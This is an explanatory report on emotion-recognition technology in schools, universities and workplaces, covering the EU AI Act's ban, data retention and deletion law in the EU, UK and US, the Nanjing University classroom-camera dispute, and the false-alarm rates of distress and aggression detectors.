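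Even on the generous reading, the university has to show that the tags are strictly necessary and proportionate, and check whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. The European Commission expects limits on how long the system runs, whom it covers and how widely it operates. It suggests safeguards such as a written expert opinion on the particular use, and it rules out using the data for anything else.

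That last requirement may be the hardest to meet. If this student can follow the lecturer's tone from a large picture of the lecturer's face and better plain captions, the tags are not strictly necessary. A student who has tried both and still misses the jokes would have a stronger case. Tags for the whole audience would not meet the requirement, because most of the audience can hear.

National law could also remove the exception for lecturers. The AI Act lets EU countries adopt rules that protect workers better, and the Commission gives the example of a law against using emotion recognition at work for medical purposes. Such a law could leave a deaf student with fewer options in one EU country than in another.

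### Other possible ways out

It is safest to caption the sound without estimating the emotion. A university can put loud words in bold and mark long pauses, because the software then describes expressions that anyone in the room can hear. The ban depends on how the software works as well as what it displays. A university could probably offer the vibrations in *Fuzzy Feelings* that came directly from the voice, but not those based on a model's estimate of arousal, since the Commission counts emotional arousal as an emotion. Captions that turn red for unpleasant feelings would be banned even though they never name a feeling.

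A university might also argue that it bought the software for transcription and that the emotion tags are a secondary feature. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers secondary features, and gives the example of software that monitors students during a test and identifies their emotions. But the Commission gives an almost identical exam example, in which the ban applies once the institution also uses the software to detect emotions. The same reasoning should cover captions.

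Splitting the product into a transcription program and a separate emotion module is unlikely to help either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems with a combined purpose as one, so that a provider can't avoid high-risk rules through software design. A regulator could easily take the same approach here.

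The law is less clear when a product can infer emotions but the university has switched that function off. The university is then not using the product to infer emotions, but a footnote in the 2025 guidelines suggests that a company may breach the ban just by placing a system with that ability on the market. A company selling captions to universities would therefore be safer removing the function from the version it sells them.

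Kupiec thinks the ban applies only where the system's output can affect the learner's legal or factual situation. The Commission's examples give this view some support. Trainee actors and teachers may use emotion recognition in a role-play if the results can't influence their marks or certificates, and call-centre staff may use it for personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect their work. By analogy, a university could argue that emotion tags visible only to a deaf student don't affect the lecturer's job.

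The analogy is weak. In the training examples, people use the software to improve their own performance, whereas the lecturer gets nothing from the tags. Article 5(1)(f) also doesn't require an effect on anyone's position. And the Commission treats systems that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid work teams on video calls as prohibited, even though they typically aim to foster social awareness and prevent conflict. That example also covers most of the recorded meeting, where an employer stores emotion tags about its staff.

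Even on Kupiec's reading, the tags could affect the lecturer's factual situation. Many universities ask students to evaluate their lecturers. A student who has seen "bored" beside a lecturer's words for twelve weeks may give a lower score, and the department may use the class's average score in a promotion decision.

The university would also find it hard to present the lecturer as a bystander. The Commission says the ban does not cover a system that screens a stadium crowd for aggression and sometimes infers the emotions of security staff, because assessing the staff is not its main aim. In a lecture, however, the software is meant to analyse the lecturer's voice. The bystander argument is stronger for a student whose question happens to reach the lecturer's microphone.

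The table applies this reasoning to several versions of the lecture and to the classroom dashboard.

| Set-up | Likely result under Article 5(1)(f) | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| The university's captions put loud words in bold and estimate no emotion | Allowed | Fairly well settled |
| A deaf student switches on affective captions on her own phone | The ban doesn't bind the student | Fairly well settled |
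| The university gives live emotion tags to one deaf student who needs them | Allowed only if access for deaf people is a medical reason | Unsettled |
| The university shows the tags to the whole audience | Prohibited | Fairly well settled |
| The department uses the tags to review the lecturer's teaching | Prohibited | Settled |
| A school shows teachers each pupil's estimated mood or attention | Prohibited | Settled |

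### Why the classroom dashboard has no similar defence

A school that uses a dashboard like Jie and Li's to estimate pupils' moods meets every condition of the ban. The pupils are in an education institution, the software analyses their faces and voices, and the teacher doesn't need it to compensate for a disability. The ban applies to students of any age, whether the class meets online or in person.

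The European Commission does not accept a school's wish to notice unhappy children as a medical reason for inferring their emotions. Its guidelines do not treat assessing students' well-being, motivation or satisfaction with learning as a medical use, and even a system intended to detect depression in an education institution remains prohibited. The rule is strict, since such a system might occasionally find a child whom everyone else had missed. But the Commission leaves room for therapeutic use of a certified medical device, which is very different from monitoring a whole class.

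The safety exception is slightly less settled. Noori points out that the guidelines don't explicitly decide whether a school may use software to detect that a student is furious and about to become violent. Preventing an assault would protect life and health, so the exception could apply to a specific, serious threat. A school that analysed every student all year in case one became violent would probably fail the strict necessity requirement.

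### High-risk duties outside the ban

Outside workplaces and education, the AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, so it is lawful under the Act only if the provider and deployer meet extra requirements. The same requirements apply when a school or employer can justify emotion recognition on medical or safety grounds. A university that justified emotion captions for deaf students on those grounds would still have to meet them.

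The high-risk requirements include rules on training data quality, risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Noori stresses two requirements that matter to disabled people, which are that providers must test for bias and that the systems must be accessible. Bias testing would be valuable for affective captions because there is little evidence of how well emotion models work on the voices of deaf and autistic speakers.

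A provider can sometimes exempt a high-risk system that poses no significant risk, but according to the European Commission's draft, not if the system profiles people. Profiling broadly means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, and inferring how a person feels would often count. Adding a human check doesn't change the high-risk classification.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The amendment kept the ban on emotion inference at work and in education.

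The delay leaves a gap in the rules for uses outside the ban. A housing association that uses emotion tags in calls with its tenants already has to tell them about the tags under Article 50(3). But until December 2027, the high-risk rules don't require the company that made the software to show that the tags are reasonably accurate or to tell the association how often they are wrong.

### Enforcement

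The ban took effect in February 2025, but its enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026, according to a report published by the Council of the European Union. When the report was written, some EU countries had not yet chosen their enforcement authorities. By December 2026, regulators had had only about four months to enforce the ban under those rules.

The Budapest Bank decision of 2022 applied the GDPR, but it is still the most useful guide to how a regulator might treat a lecturer's voice. The Hungarian authority ordered the bank to stop including emotions in its voice analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also required a separate balancing of interests for the bank's employees because of their subordinate position. The AI Act has since replaced that balancing with a ban, so an employer can no longer justify emotion inference simply by showing a strong business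 interest.

A university that wants to provide affective captions could ask its national authority for advice before the term begins. In the meantime, captions that show only sound would be safer, because the student would still get some of the missing information and no system would infer the lecturer's emotions.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

At the end of 2025, the United States had no federal ban on inferring emotions in schools or workplaces. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives parents access to their children's education records and restricts disclosure, but it doesn't stop a school from estimating a child's mood. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment comes closer to a ban. In programmes funded by the US Department of Education, it requires schools to get a parent's consent before making a pupil take part in an analysis that reveals mental or psychological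 problems. This rule might cover a dashboard said to detect depression, but probably not one that measured boredom.

American state laws often focus on identity. New York banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, and its legal definition of biometric identifying technology concerns verifying who someone is. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, but software that estimates a speaker's mood without creating one may fall outside that law. So American universities are freer than European ones to give a deaf student emotion tags, and American schools are freer to buy a dashboard.

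The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(f) either. Its version of the GDPR defines biometric data in nearly the same way as the EU's, so a mood estimate that identifies nobody is usually ordinary personal data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in 2022 about the risks of immature emotion analysis technology but did not prohibit it. A school would have to show that its dashboard was lawful, fair and necessary, which would be difficult but not impossible.

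Under UK law, a university has to balance the interests of the deaf student and the lecturer. The Equality Act 2010 in Great Britain, and separate disability legislation in Northern Ireland, require universities to make reasonable adjustments for deaf students, which can include providing aids. Data protection law protects the lecturer. A university in Belfast could lawfully conclude that live emotion tags for one student were a reasonable adjustment. Under EU law, a university in Dublin would first have to establish that helping a deaf student recognise a lecturer's tone was a medical reason.

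## What is kept afterwards, and for how long

Suppose the university in Belfast provides the tags, and its software labels a lecturer's emotion every two seconds. A 50-minute lecture produces 1,500 labels, and 30 lectures produce 45,000, all about one named lecturer. The deaf student reads each label in a moment and then has little use for it. But if the university keeps the labels, anyone with access can search for every time the lecturer was labelled irritated, or compare her labels from October with those from March.

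The cost of storage won't discourage this. At 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, the 25 hours of sound would take up about 2.9 gigabytes. Each label and its time need perhaps 20 bytes, so all 45,000 would take up less space than a typical phone photograph. The software's mistakes would stay on file too. If it wrongly labels her "irritated" only 2% of the time, the record will contain 900 false "irritated" labels.

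### What can remain of a lecture

| What remains | What someone could do with it later |
|---|---|
| Sound recording | Replay it, check a label against it or run a newer model on it |
| Voice measurements | Infer emotions again without the recording, or recognise the lecturer elsewhere if they include a voiceprint |
| Emotion labels | Search, count and chart her moods |
| Transcript with tags | See which topic or question went with which mood |
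| Model trained on any of these | Analyse other people, or recognise her voice if the developer tuned the model to it |

A recording reveals the most, because a later model may infer things from it that no software can infer today. It is also the best evidence against a wrong label. Suppose a lecturer reads out an angry letter from 1848 and the software tags her as "angry". Anyone who replays the lecture will hear that she was reading a letter, but if the university has deleted the sound and kept the label, nobody can check. Because recordings expose far more than labels do, it would be better to delete the label no later than the sound than to keep every recording.

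A transcript tagged with emotions links a speaker's mood to its apparent cause. Chin and colleagues, who built Caption Studio, want a retention policy in place before anyone starts profiling voices.

### A label that disappears and a label in a log

A hearing student who notices that the lecturer is irritated will probably remember that a broken projector caused it, but the memory soon fades and nobody else can consult it. A logged emotion label stays on record without mentioning the cause, and people who weren't in the room may see it.

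A log could also protect the lecturer. If a student accused her of shouting, she could point to an hour of "calm" labels, though a recording would be much better evidence. The same log could count against her if the software had misread her voice. She would have a stronger reason to want a log if only she could open it.

Under the GDPR, even a label that lasts two seconds is personal data, and the university needs a legal ground for producing it. Keeping the label adds duties to protect it, decide when to delete it and give the lecturer a copy if she asks. The AI Act's ban on emotion inference in education applies whether or not the estimates are stored, so a school can't make a prohibited dashboard lawful by deleting them immediately.

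An emotion label can also remain in a server log, a crash report or a backup after it disappears from the screen. The speaker and the caption reader usually have no way to find out whether it has.

### Four principles for keeping data

Article 5 of the GDPR contains four principles that bear directly on stored labels, and UK law has close equivalents.

Purpose limitation, the main legal limit on function creep, requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and not use them for an incompatible one. If the university produces tags to help a deaf student follow a lecture, it shouldn't use them to review the lecturer's teaching.

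Data minimisation means processing only what the purpose requires. A label every two seconds is more than anyone needs to follow a lecture. If the software showed a label only when the lecturer's tone changed, perhaps twice a minute, it would produce 100 per lecture and 3,000 over the course.

Storage limitation means that an organisation may keep data that identify someone only as long as the purpose requires. For live captions, that is a few seconds. A student who revises from the transcript has a good reason to keep the words until the exam, and perhaps a tag that marks a remark as a joke. Keeping the whole series of inferred moods is much harder to justify. Schools don't always set such limits for other data. England's national pupil database has kept named records indefinitely since 2002, according to Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*.

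Accuracy is the hardest principle to apply to data about emotions. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, but first someone has to establish that an emotion label is inaccurate.

### Correcting a record of what someone felt

The pupil database shows how correction normally works. Privacy International reports that some schools in England could guess a pupil's ethnicity when the parents had not given it. A parent who discovers a wrong guess can supply the right answer. An emotion label is harder to correct, because a lecturer who finds herself labelled "irritated" at 10:42 on 14 October may no longer remember how she felt, and the university has no independent way to check.

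The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *Nowak* (2017), after an Irish trainee accountant asked to see his exam script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. But the right to correction didn't let him replace his wrong answers, because accuracy depends on what the data are for, and an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day of the exam.

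Whether a label is wrong depends on what the university says its labels record. If they record how the lecturer sounded, "irritated" is wrong when most listeners would disagree, whatever she felt. If they record her feelings, her own account should count for more than the software's label. The university could also describe the label as "the software's estimate". That would be more honest, and accurate even when the estimate was wrong, but it would leave the lecturer with nothing to correct.

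The GDPR also lets people complete a record by adding a statement, such as "I had a cold that week". This could help with one disputed label but not with thousands. At ten seconds per label, the lecturer would need 125 hours to get through all 45,000, five times as long as the lectures, so deleting the whole series is the only practical remedy.

### Access, deletion and trained models

Under the GDPR, the lecturer can request a copy of her data and ask who has received it and how long the university plans to keep it. The university normally has a month to answer. The transcript of a recorded meeting also contains tags for other people's moods, so the organisation should give each participant their own tags and, where necessary, remove their colleagues' tags.

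A lecturer can have the emotion labels deleted if the university no longer needs them for their original purpose or had no right to produce them. There are exceptions. For example, the university could keep labels it needs to defend itself in a legal dispute. A lecturer who complains about the software may therefore give the university a reason to keep the labels longer.

Deleting data is harder once someone has trained a model on it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, and removing a recording from the training set afterwards changes none of them. The surest method is to retrain the model without the recording, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, to reduce the recording's influence on the existing model, but it is hard to prove that the influence has gone.

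Regulators sometimes require a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 US regulators made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

How much this matters to the lecturer depends on the model. A model trained on thousands of voices probably contains no retrievable record that she sounded irritated in October, but one that a company has tuned to her voice is much more clearly about her. Lectures published online may also become training material. BLB&G (2026), a US law firm that brings class actions, describes lawsuits alleging that Meta, Google and NVIDIA unlawfully used voiceprints from public audio to train AI models.

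### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires private organisations that hold voiceprints to publish a retention schedule. They must destroy a voiceprint once it has served the purpose they collected it for, or within three years of their last contact with the person, whichever comes first. Before collecting one, they must tell the person in writing why they want it and how long they will keep it, and get a written release.

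People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. A 2024 amendment limits how these sums add up, so a company that unlawfully collected the same lecturer's voiceprint in the same way at 30 lectures would owe her at most one payment for the collection.

A mood label alone probably falls outside the act. But captioning software often has to tell speakers apart to decide whose emotion it is labelling, and that step may create a voiceprint. The act could then cover the file that links her name to the 45,000 labels, but not the labels themselves.

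It is unclear when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Varona (2026), in *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, reports that a federal judge in California refused in June to end an Illinois woman's case against Meta. Meta argued that it had never used her recordings to identify her. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the judge replied that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies if Meta could have done so, but declined to draw an exact line between a recording and a voiceprint.

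Retention matters for meeting software, which often attaches names to what people say. The plaintiff in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI* attended an online meeting where the host, an Illinois non-profit, had turned on the Fireflies assistant. She had no Fireflies account and says she never gave written consent (Workplace Privacy Report, *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, 2026). Her complaint also alleges that Fireflies keeps voiceprints, including those of people who don't use it, and has no public retention and destruction policy (National Law Review, *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers*, 2026).

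The act gives a lecturer little protection against her own university. It doesn't apply to state or local government agencies, which probably include public universities, or to contractors while they work for such agencies. It also exempts financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law. Federal judges have dismissed cases against private universities because those that handle student loans can count as financial institutions.

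### When keeping data makes the company a listener

Retention can affect whether a captioning company is legally an eavesdropper. A company that only provides a tool can argue that the meeting's host is the one recording. This argument is weaker if the company keeps the conversation for its own use.

Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, made this argument in a class action in California. In August 2026, the judge let the main claims proceed, accepting that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their conversations (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). The complaint plausibly alleged that Otter had kept conversations and used them to develop its own models (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). The plaintiffs could therefore argue that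 Otter was a third party listening in. The judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a similar decision about Invoca, which analyses phone calls. The court accepted that undisclosed sentiment detection could amount to eavesdropping, in part because Invoca could allegedly use the data for its own purposes. A captioning company would face less legal risk if it could not access the conversation after displaying the captions.

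### Data from children under 13

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave companies that collect data online from American children under 13 until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The current text, in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, bans keeping a child's personal information indefinitely. A company must publish a written policy that states why it collects the information, its business need for keeping it and when it will delete it. The FTC estimated that a company would need about ten hours to write the policy.

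The FTC first proposed treating "data derived from voice data" as a biometric identifier, which could have covered many mood estimates. Companies objected that the phrase was too broad. The FTC replaced it with voiceprints, partly because some data derived from a voice can't identify a child. A mood label that a company stores beside a pupil's name is probably still personal information, because the rule also covers information about a child that a company combines with an identifier.

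A retention policy needs to cover each type of data, because someone who knows only that a recording has been deleted may wrongly assume that the transcript has been too. In 2023, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked.

The FTC had also proposed rules for schools but left them unfinished, because the US Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy regulations. Under existing guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education.

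### Whether a mood label is an education record

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act defines education records as those that directly relate to a student and are maintained by a school or someone acting for it. The definition doesn't mention emotions, but the label "anxious" stored under a pupil's name in a dashboard seems to fit it. An estimate that disappears after a few seconds probably doesn't, because nobody maintains it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court associated the word "maintain" with filing cabinets and permanent databases.

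Notes that a teacher uses only as a memory aid, and shares with nobody except a substitute, are not education records. A teacher can therefore keep a notebook entry such as "Sam seemed upset" private, but Sam's parents could inspect the same observation if it were in a shared dashboard.

If stored mood labels are education records, parents can inspect them within 45 days of asking. They can also ask the school to amend a label that is inaccurate or misleading, and can add a statement if it refuses after a hearing. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on starting college. Access could make matters worse for a 15-year-old who is hiding her misery from her parents, because they could read the software's guesses. The act sets no general deadline for deleting the labels, and a lecturer can't use it to see labels of her own mood, since those are not about a student.

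### Processing on the device and deleting the sound

Captioning companies' promises about storage differ mainly in what they cover. Google promises never to store Live Caption's audio or captions, which clearly covers a tag that appears in the captions. The company behind the Mira glasses promises only not to store audio, and Rylo saves in-person transcripts automatically. A more useful policy would give separate deletion times for audio, voice measurements, emotion labels and transcripts, and would state whether the company trains models on any of them.

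If speech is processed on the device, the company has no recording to lose in a data breach, hand to the police or use for training. The friend in a private conversation has to trust only the deaf adult, whom they already know. But a saved transcript is as easy to forward from a phone as from a server, and a thief who unlocks the phone can read it.

A company that analyses speech on its servers can delete the audio straight away. The FTC considered a general exception for biometric data that companies promptly delete, but decided against it. Opponents had argued that regulators would struggle to verify deletion and that even data held briefly could be stolen or misused. One consumer group feared that companies would delete very little and still use the data for other purposes. A company that provides affective captions could easily do this, since it can truthfully say that it deletes all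 audio within seconds while keeping every emotion label.

### Federated learning in Moodle

Developers often want to keep recordings so that they can improve their models. Federated learning is a way to train a shared model without collecting the recordings. Each device trains its own copy and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them and sends back an updated model. With N devices, the change to the shared model is

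Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

If three phones would change one of the model's numbers by 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, the server changes it by 0.02.

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) describes a system that estimates students' emotions from their faces, voices and written work. It was built into Moodle, software that many universities use to run their courses. The study involved 150 students in Ecuador, who used their own phones, tablets and laptops.

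When the federated system reported an emotion, it was right 87% of the time (its precision), and its recall was 85%. DeepFace, which collects data centrally, had 90% precision and 88% recall. The federated system's precision was only 78% for anxiety, and two experts who reviewed a sample agreed with just 70.4% of its "anxiety" labels.

After the system was introduced, average student engagement, measured by activity such as forum posts and submitted assignments, rose from 67.5% to 77.6% (a relative increase of 15%). Average marks rose from 71.2% to 79.7% (12%). Gutiérrez and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they compared one semester with another, so an easier exam or a different set of courses could also explain the increases.

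The system encrypted each device's changes to the shared model on their way to the server, which stops outsiders from reading them but not whoever runs the server. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who has such changes can sometimes reconstruct the original training data. Students could withdraw and have their data erased, but erasing the data doesn't remove its earlier contribution to the shared model.

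Federated learning can protect the photographs and recordings used for training by keeping them on students' own devices, but it does not protect the emotion labels that the model produces. Teachers were supposed to see only the overall mood of the class, yet a sample screen from the instructor's view shows the label "anxiety" and a confidence score for a single student's forum post. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the display as anonymous, but a teacher may well recognise who wrote a post. The system also compared its estimates with students' later participation and grades, and the researchers plotted individual students' marks by their dominant emotion. They now hold a dataset of "sensitive emotional information" that other authorised researchers can ask to use.

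## What changes when a whole school or university is monitored

The 150 students in the Moodle study could withdraw and have their data erased, but a pupil whose school analyses every classroom can opt out only by leaving the school.

The sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details, for purposes such as influence, management or protection. A deaf adult who glances at an emotion tag beside a friend's remark isn't doing this in any ordinary sense, but a school that estimates every pupil's mood in every lesson is. This holds even if the school's only aim is to find unhappy children, since Lyon's definition includes protection. Calling a school's mood dashboard surveillance therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

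A student who dislikes the camera in one lecture theatre can choose another course, but that doesn't help if every room has a camera. Monitoring the whole institution also turns passing estimates into records it can compare. If a school with 1,000 pupils makes one estimate per pupil per minute during five hours of lessons, it collects 300,000 estimates a day and 57 million in a school year of 190 days. It can then rank classes, compare a pupil's estimates with those from last spring, or match estimated moods with marks and absences.

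Scoring everybody also makes it easy to attach consequences, even without AI. Wuhan University's School of Urban Design gives attendance and students' raised heads a 30% weight in its assessment of classroom teaching, according to *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). Lecturers who rank among the university's ten lowest in two consecutive evaluations can't be a course's main lecturer the next term. Some lecturers will always be in the bottom ten, even if everyone teaches well. The magazine gives this as an example of inspection by people, who can visit only some lessons, whereas software can produce the same figures for every lesson.

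Ray and Boitey (2026) report in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* that large urban schools in the United States with more low-income and minority students use surveillance technology disproportionately. They also report concerns about a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of increased policing. A school that watches some pupils more closely will catch more of their misbehaviour, which can then look like a reason to keep watching them.

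### The dispute at Nanjing University

In the summer of 2026, Nanjing University refitted 113 classrooms on its Xianlin campus at a cost of more than 31.5 million yuan (about $4.7 million). According to *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site The Paper, the tender called for face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students who are looking up. That autumn, students learned that the system would record attendance in certain courses for a week. One teacher told a class that attendance would directly affect their coursework marks and might lead to their exam results being cancelled.

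A screenshot of such a system then spread online. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reports that it showed 159 students expected, 95 present and 70 late, with an attendance rate of 59.75% and a heads-up rate of 92.63%. That heads-up rate matches 88 of the 95 students present, and the other seven may have been looking down to take notes.

Students objected that nobody had asked for their consent. They worried that the university and its technology suppliers might hold their facial data. Some were also uncomfortable with software counting raised heads, even if it identified nobody.

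The university replied on 4 November in a statement in Chinese (南京大学, 2026). It denied that attendance would count towards marks or that a higher authority had ordered the check. It said it planned to test automatic attendance counts that term to provide objective data for teaching reforms. It also said that "without authorisation" the system doesn't collect faces or other biometric features in teaching or perform facial recognition. It said the system no longer counts how many students look up, because students now learn in more varied ways.

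"No longer" implies that the system once did count them. The university also didn't explain whose authorisation would permit facial recognition. It attributed the screenshot to someone who was inspecting teaching online at its Suzhou campus in May. This suggests that people inspecting teaching there could already see heads-up rates, though the screenshot doesn't show the refitted Xianlin classrooms.

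全国教育辟谣平台, an official Chinese platform for correcting rumours about education, defended the university in *智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026). It warned that people often mistake a technical option in a tender for a function in use. The warning is fair, but students have no way to check which functions are switched on. The platform also noted that Chinese law treats facial data as sensitive and requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and separate consent. A count of raised heads that identifies nobody may well fall outside those rules.

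The platform recommended that before installing a system, universities tell staff and students what it can do, how the university will use the data and whether there is an alternative. In the *Beijing News* article *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, 马 (2026) similarly wrote that universities may follow every legal step in buying these systems but often neglect to ask the people who will sit in front of the cameras.

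### What other Chinese universities do with the figures

Several other universities count raised heads and attendance automatically but use the results very differently, according to *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), a report by the business news site Caixin (财新网). One leading university in Shaanxi put cameras in all its multimedia classrooms several years ago, but an associate professor there told 中国新闻周刊 that the figures are only background for research on teaching and don't affect lecturers' pay and promotion or students' marks.

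Students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University said staff had indicated that heads-up rates and the share of occupied front-row seats were becoming part of lecturers' evaluations, according to Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026). Some universities rank their departments, and some systems raise an alert when a lecturer arrives late or takes a phone call, according to the Guangming Daily article *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (2026). One professor interviewed for the article said many universities have a system but no rules for it.

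Institutions can also be careless about who has access to the records. Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, told Sixth Tone that her institution installed its system during the winter break and she learned of it only afterwards. At first, any staff member who logged in could see every instructor's records. After strong objections, the institution limited access to teachers and senior administrators.

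A heads-up rate measures only posture. A manager who reads it as attention or interest is inferring a mental state, but a student with a raised head may be listening, bored or looking at the clock. Reporting the rate as 92.63% also suggests more precision than a class of 95 allows, since one student lowering their head changes it by more than a percentage point.

Guangming Daily also reports that one unnamed university found an error rate of about 12% in its heads-up figures, mostly because the software mistook note-taking for inattention. This is weak evidence because the newspaper took the number from another article. If that rate applied to the class in the screenshot, the software would have misjudged about 11 students, more than the seven it counted as looking down.

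### Earlier classroom systems

Some earlier systems did more than count students. In 2018, a high school in Hangzhou tried cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software sorted their expressions into seven categories, including happy, angry and surprised, and gave the teacher a running estimate of their attention. The school reportedly suspended the system after a public outcry.

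In 2019, a primary school in Jinhua stopped using headbands that were supposed to measure concentration from electrical activity in the brain. The same year, China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing installed facial recognition in some classrooms to check attendance and behaviour. An education ministry official responded that the ministry would curb and regulate the technology in schools. Seven years later, Nanjing University still requested facial recognition in a tender.

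In Hong Kong, dozens of schools used a program called 4 Little Trees while pupils studied at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. It used webcams to estimate pupils' emotions from their faces and reported its estimates to teachers. It is unclear how many schools kept it once classrooms reopened. In the United States, Intel and Classroom Technologies were developing software in 2022 to detect whether students in online classes looked bored, distracted or confused. Critics repeated psychologists' earlier doubts about reading feelings from faces.

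Facial recognition, which identifies people but doesn't necessarily estimate their mood, has spread more widely than emotion recognition. Privacy International cites reports of its use in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. In Serbia, investigators had to search purchasing records to discover that schools had cameras capable of facial recognition. A school that can already identify pupils by their faces would find it easier to turn anonymous mood estimates into a file on each pupil.

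### Systems that listen

All these systems except the headbands work mainly from pictures. Nanjing University's may be a partial exception, as China Digital Times says it can reportedly flag "sensitive words" in classroom discussions. That would involve analysing what people say rather than how they say it.

Some US schools have bought microphones designed to detect aggression. The news organisation ProPublica tested one in 2019, as Kao and Gillum describe in *Methodology*. The software measures the voice dozens of times a second and scores the measurements from 0 to 1. If the score stays above a set threshold for long enough, the device raises an alarm. The software responds mostly to high pitch and a rough, strained tone. It ignores loudness because that depends on how far away the speaker is.

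Kao and Gillum recorded 40 students at two high schools, partly while they played games such as Pictionary. The researchers saw no aggression in about two hours of group recording, yet the software raised 565 alarms, roughly one every 13 seconds. Shouts and screams caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. Kao and Gillum caution that this doesn't represent the rate of false alarms in normal operation.

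They also asked pairs of students to scream or shout. The device responded to 30 of the 65 sounds that listeners judged aggressive and to 17 of the other 50. Two girls set it off regularly by laughing, singing or just talking. The software company acknowledged that its product was imperfect but said it gave valuable early warning when properly calibrated. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, says that even an accurate detector of aggressive voices would miss "cold anger", a quiet fury that violent people show at least as often as loud anger.

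The test is old, and newer software may do better. But Ray and Boitey say schools still often adopt listening devices without evidence that they are reliable. One current device, the Halo 3C, looks like a smoke detector and senses vaping, but also uses a microphone to detect aggression, gunshots and calls for help. 404 Media's *It looks like a school vape detector* describes how a teenager who noticed the devices at school showed that one could be turned into a listening bug.

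Researchers are also developing tools that analyse feelings in classroom speech. The *Speech Technology* page of the University of Maryland's Center for Educational Data Science and Innovation describes a model that will score speech for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control). It will use both the words and the sound, because a pupil who says "I can't do this" could be frustrated, resigned or playfully asking for help.

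The Maryland researchers are separately working on identifying who is speaking. When a pupil talks for more than ten seconds, the system's top three guesses include the right name 95.8% of the time. This would help a teacher see which pupils rarely contribute. Combined with the emotion model, it could also create a record of how each named pupil sounded. The system is a research project, not a product used across schools, and it is closer to affective captions than any of the Chinese camera systems are.

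### A good detector can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, 20 of them in serious distress. It buys a detector with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the distressed pupils) and 90% specificity (it correctly doesn't flag 90% of the others). These numbers are illustrative, and the evidence on natural speech suggests that real detectors are less accurate.

The detector flags 18 of the 20 distressed pupils and misses two. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 pupils. Of the 116 pupils it flags, only 18, or about 16%, are in distress. In general, if p is the share of pupils in distress, the share of alarms that are right is

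(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Most alarms are wrong because, for every pupil who could trigger a true alarm, there are 49 who could trigger a false one. The table shows how the result changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
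| 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 98% | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| 99% | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 18 | About 1 | 95% |

If a counsellor spends 20 minutes with each of the 116 pupils, one round of alarms takes almost 39 hours. The 98 unnecessary chats may be justified by finding 18 children who need help, if the chats are kind and nobody keeps a record. The harm is greater if the school rings 98 families or stores 98 false labels. Staff may also be less attentive to the two distressed pupils the software missed.

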